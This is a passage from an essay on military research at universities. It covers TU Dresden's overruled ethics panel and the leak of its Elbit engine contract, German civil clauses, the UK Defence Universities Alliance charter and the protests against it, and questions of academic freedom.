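The rectorate, which runs the university, approved the contract anyway and has not publicly explained why. A spokesman told taz that the details were confidential and that the rectorate highly valued the freedom of research, which the German constitution protects. The university told TAG24 that it had coordinated its approach with the federal export office and that none of its rules excluded military research.

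These answers suggest that the university was entitled to take the contract. The panel had considered whether the university should take it, and the rectorate has not publicly answered that question.

There is a reasonable case for keeping such a panel advisory, since a veto would let 16 people forbid a colleague's research because they disapproved of another country's war. But advice has little influence if the people who receive it can ignore it without explanation. The panel's concerns were also confidential, so nobody outside could compare them with the rectorate's reasons until the leak. TU Dresden could leave the decision with the rectorate but require it to publish its reasons whenever it overrules the panel. The rectorate could do so without revealing anything about the engine.

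The case is also awkward for supporters of critical engagement, because the panel did what they would want and the project still went ahead unchanged.

### The leak and the future of the panel

In late March a left-wing student group, the SDS, published a video about the contract and then protested during a university senate meeting. The student council learned of the project only through leaked documents. The rectorate reported the leak to the police, and in mid-April it told the panel that it planned to change the membership.

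Accounts of these events differ. Anadolu (2026), the Turkish news agency, reported that students wanted the university to withdraw complaints against panel members. According to taz, the complaint was against persons unknown, although the rectorate apparently suspects a member of the panel. People close to the panel told TAG24 that the rectorate had temporarily dissolved it, but the university said the panel still existed and was continuing its work.

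The rectorate denies that it is changing the panel in response to the protests. It says that trust has broken down and that new members could discuss ethical and legal questions freely again. Confidentiality does help members speak frankly, and companies won't show their plans to a panel that leaks. But if members vote against a contract, leak nothing and are soon replaced, their successors may hesitate to vote against one, whatever the rectorate intends.

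The student council wants the university to drop the complaint, explain its decision and publish all current research contracts with a military or dual-use connection. A student group close to the Christian Democrats has praised the university's "realignment" towards defence research, but the university denies that there has been one. According to taz, the engine project is finished and the result is secret.

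### Civil clauses

More than 70 German universities have pledged to avoid military cooperation, in what are known as civil clauses. TU Dresden has no such clause. Its constitution commits it to "high ethical standards" and to shaping a peaceful world, but people who think arming Israel makes the world more peaceful could cite those words as easily as people who think the opposite. A civil clause would have given the panel a clearer rule to cite.

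Rees doubts that universities can draw such lines clearly. If a university votes to prohibit military research, someone has to decide whether that covers a study of bone healing that would also help military hospitals. This is a strong objection to a clause that tries to exclude everything with a military use, but a much weaker one to a clause that excludes contracts with arms companies. A ban on such contracts would have ruled out the Elbit test without any argument about what "military" means.

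Rees also thinks the source of the money is a poor test, because anyone can use openly published research. That is true of a published algorithm, but TU Dresden's results are secret, so Elbit benefits most. A clause against secret work for arms companies would still miss plenty of research that armies find useful, but that is not a reason to accept the obvious cases.

Germany's constitution makes civil clauses harder to defend, since a university needs a strong justification to restrict its professors' research. Politicians have turned against the clauses too. Friedrich Merz opposed them in 2023, before he became chancellor, and his government's coalition agreement promises support for security and defence research. In 2024 Bavaria banned civil clauses at its state universities by law, though individual professors there may still decline military work.

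The German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, has called for funding programmes and better security so that universities can do more defence-related research. It also said that each university should decide for itself how to contribute to peace and security. A ban on civil clauses takes part of that decision away from universities.

### The UK Defence Universities Alliance

The British government has asked its universities for the opposite pledge. On 13 July 2026 it launched the Defence Universities Alliance at the University of Manchester. It had planned for up to 20 founding members, but almost 100 universities applied and it chose 35. The 35 include Oxford, UCL, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Queen's University Belfast, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner*.

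Members sign a charter. In the text that the ministry published for applicants in April, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026), they commit to:

- "actively growing" their research in fields relevant to defence and national security, in support of defence aims
- publicising their defence-related work and the importance of supporting defence
- promoting defence careers as part of balanced and impartial careers guidance, and letting defence companies and the armed forces attend careers events
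- supporting courses that the defence sector needs and training for its existing staff
- meeting standards of research security and research integrity.

In return, the Ministry of Defence offers members guidance on what it needs, a chance to influence its plans, and better access to officials, ministers and companies. Membership brings no money for now, but the ministry's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) leaves open "exclusive, or advantaged" funding for members later. Universities may leave at any time without penalty, and the ministry may end the membership of any university that acts against the alliance's aims.

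The charter commits the university as a whole to doing more defence research and to publicly emphasising the importance of defence. It does not specify a weapon or project, and it does not oblige any professor to take a military contract. The ministry chose the members partly on their commitment to defence research and to promoting defence publicly. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026), promotion and collaboration make up a third of an applicant's score, the same share as research. One criterion is a plan for "becoming more public" about the university's support for defence.

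The government gives its main reasons in the Ministry of Defence's *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance*. It believes the country faces a "new era of threat", and it wants a "whole of society" approach in which schools, financial firms and universities all contribute to defence. Luke Pollard, the minister who launched the alliance, spoke of preparing for "warfighting readiness". The government also expects the alliance to create jobs across the country and turn research into medical advances as well as "battlefield advantage".

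With a war in Ukraine, these are serious reasons to train more engineers and pay for more research, but weaker reasons for a university to promote the importance of defence. How much defence Britain needs is a political question on which a university's historians, economists and students disagree, and the university can teach cyber security without answering it for them.

### What students and staff objected to

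Students blocked entrances during the Manchester launch, and one climbed onto the roof, according to The Tab's *Students campaign against the University of Manchester joining defence alliance*. At Lancaster, where Suchman is a professor, several student societies signed a petition for the university to leave. The Tab's *Lancaster student societies sign petition against university joining defence alliance* (2026) quotes a society member who pointed out that students had voted for campaigns for more ethical careers. Staff at Cardiff and Swansea passed union motions against membership, and 54 student union officers from around the UK signed an open letter, as Mansfield reported in *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance*.

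Many of the critics object to the military purpose of the research itself. Demilitarise Education's *Defence Universities Alliance* argues that universities accept "moral complicity" in the deaths caused by weapons they help to develop. This argument will not persuade universities that think Britain's defence is just, for the same reasons it would not persuade a researcher who takes a military grant with a clear conscience.

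Other critics fear that military priorities will displace research on poverty, health and the climate. It is too early to tell whether they will, especially while membership brings no funding. Rees describes how the shift could happen gradually, as a university builds secure laboratories and hires staff with security clearance whose jobs depend on the next contract. After ten years, leaving the alliance might still carry no formal penalty, but closing the laboratories would be expensive.

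Staff at Manchester and Cardiff also complained that nobody had consulted them. This complaint is harder to dismiss because supporters of the alliance could make it too. Cardiff replied that the union's concerns were "not representative of all staff" and that many academics wanted to contribute to national security. That may well be true, but the university could have checked by consulting staff before it joined. Swansea promised to engage with staff and students as opportunities emerge, which would be after the decision to join.

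Even sympathetic observers want more openness. In *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, the doctoral student Meghan Udale calls for clear governance and a transparent ethical review process. She also describes demands that universities publish the minutes of their decisions to join. In Wonkhe's *Whole of society defence needs an alliance that universities actually own*, a commentator calls for the alliance to define "defence-related" and share control with its members. Two ministry officials initially chair the alliance, while senior university representatives sit on a steering committee.

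### Who learns the purpose and who can stop the work

| | KAIST boycott | Dresden ethics panel | UK charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learned the purpose | Outside researchers, partly from news reports. Some of their questions went unanswered. | The 16 panel members, in confidence. The public learned of it through a leak. | Everyone can read the general aims, but the charter does not cover individual projects. |
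| Who could stop the work | KAIST. The boycotters could only make it costly to continue. | The rectorate. The panel could only voice concerns. | Each university, by refusing a project or leaving the alliance. |
| What happened | The president promised limits, and the boycott ended. | The rectorate approved the contract, and the researchers finished the project. | 35 universities joined, and students and staff protested. |

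The boycotters knew less about the work than the Dresden panel did, but they had more influence because KAIST wanted something from them. Few critics of military research have that leverage. Walsh's boycott depended on famous colleagues, the threat of "killer robots" and a university that cared about its reputation abroad. He would have had trouble finding 57 professors to boycott a university over a €30,000 engine test, even though the engine belongs to a drone that an army has already used in a war.

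The public can learn the government's purpose from the UK charter before any particular project begins. This is useful to someone who opposes all military research, but less useful to someone who would accept work on jamming-resistant ambulances and refuse work on missiles, because she can't tell from the charter which of these her department will get.

Critics could still use the charter, in which members promise to publish the defence-related research they undertake. The ministry probably wants publicity, but a student could cite that promise to ask her university for a full list of projects, which is roughly what Dresden's student council is demanding. The university might disclose only uncontroversial work, such as battlefield medicine, because the charter does not say that the list must be complete and some of the research is secret. The ministry gave applicants a standard sentence to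 use for research they could not describe at all.

### Freedom to take a contract and freedom to object

People on both sides of these disputes appeal to academic freedom. Durham University, a founding member of the alliance, states in its *Institutional approach to defence and security* that its academics are free to work with defence organisations within the law, and equally free to decline such work and to criticise the university's activities in public.

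The argument for letting academics accept defence contracts is that a majority should not decide what a scholar may study. Rees mentions that in some German states, students' rights in university government could in theory allow a majority vote to block defence research. A professor who welcomed that result might feel differently if the next vote were on her own research into the arms trade.

However, the Dresden project is a poor example of free inquiry, because Elbit, not the professor, chose the question and the results are secret. One of the main reasons to protect academic freedom is that everyone benefits when scholars can follow their own questions and publish what they find. The professor may have learned something about engines from the test, and the fee may help to maintain the chamber. But a university could decline such paid testing and still leave its professors free to study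 and publish whatever they like about engines.

People are free to object to military research only if they know about it. Members of the Dresden panel could object only in confidence, and the students couldn't object at all until somebody told them about the contract. This freedom also depends on what people risk by objecting, and a research assistant usually risks more than a professor with a permanent job.

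The April text of the UK charter mentions academic freedom only in a clause about foreign interference, though Mansfield describes the charter more broadly as requiring universities to protect academic freedom. A lecturer who felt pressure from the ministry or her own vice-chancellor would have to rely on the law and her university's rules.

Two professors in the same department can exercise both freedoms, one by testing drone engines and the other by telling newspapers that the work is a disgrace. The conflict becomes harder when the university takes a side. A civil clause stops the first professor's work. Under the alliance's charter, the second has to work for an institution that publicly promotes what she condemns. The civil clause is more restrictive, because the charter doesn't forbid anyone's research. But people who oppose civil clauses because they think universities should not take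 collective positions on war have the same reason to oppose the charter.

A university can't be completely neutral either, since one that owns an altitude chamber has to decide who may use it. Durham accepts research with military applications but refuses to invest in companies that earn money from making arms. Someone could defend this combination by arguing that a university can supervise its own research but not a company's sales. It is still a collective position on the arms trade, and staff and students can reasonably ask how the university reached it. Durham has committed to being transparent about that.
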